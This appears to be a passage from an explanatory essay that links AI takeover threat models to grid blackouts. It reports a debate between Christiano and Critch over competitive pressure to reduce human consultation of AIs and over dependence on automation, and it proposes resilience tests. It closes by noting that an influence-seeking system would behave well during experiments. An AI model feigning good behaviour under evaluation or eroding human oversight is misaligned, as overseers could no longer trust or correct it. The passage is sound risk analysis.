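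Christiano questioned this story in the discussion that followed. He asked why an AI that served its company's shareholders wouldn't warn them and work to secure food and water. Critch answered that boards would tell their AI to consult them less because consultation slowed the company down. Every board might wish the others would stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would fall behind. They also disagreed about how much preserving human values would reduce efficiency. Christiano expected only a small loss, while Critch thought that ignoring those values could give companies a decisive early advantage.

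The part of Critch's argument that applies to an ordinary outage concerns dependence on software. Switching off a faulty program is a good remedy while people can do its work, but if nobody can, the shutdown causes the shortage it was meant to prevent.

### Which premises can be tested?

Operators have restored power after every major blackout described here, including India's and Iberia's, which is good evidence about today's grids. But those recoveries relied on people who could still do the work, and Christiano and Critch make a prediction about a future with far more automation. Both sides could be right, since one is describing the present and the other that future.

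A grid company could test whether people can still manage without automation. Its staff would practise a black start without using its AI tools, its office network or the public telephone network, and repeat the exercise every few years. If recovery times lengthened as companies automated more work, that would support Christiano's claim about dependence. In 2018 a US military research agency ran a related exercise on Plum Island, off New York, in which engineers restarted an isolated grid during simulated cyberattacks.

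Regulators could also partly measure the risk of simultaneous failure. They could record which essential services rely on the same AI model, cloud region or software supplier, and test whether one bad input makes them all fail. They could also ask utilities how many spare large transformers they have and whether each would fit more than one site.

Testing Critch's premise about competition would require data on how much companies spend to keep human checks and trained staff, and on whether companies that keep them lose customers. Christiano's premise about influence-seeking is harder to test. Researchers can look for such behaviour in experiments, but a system that behaves well in order to gain influence would have reason to behave well in the experiments too.
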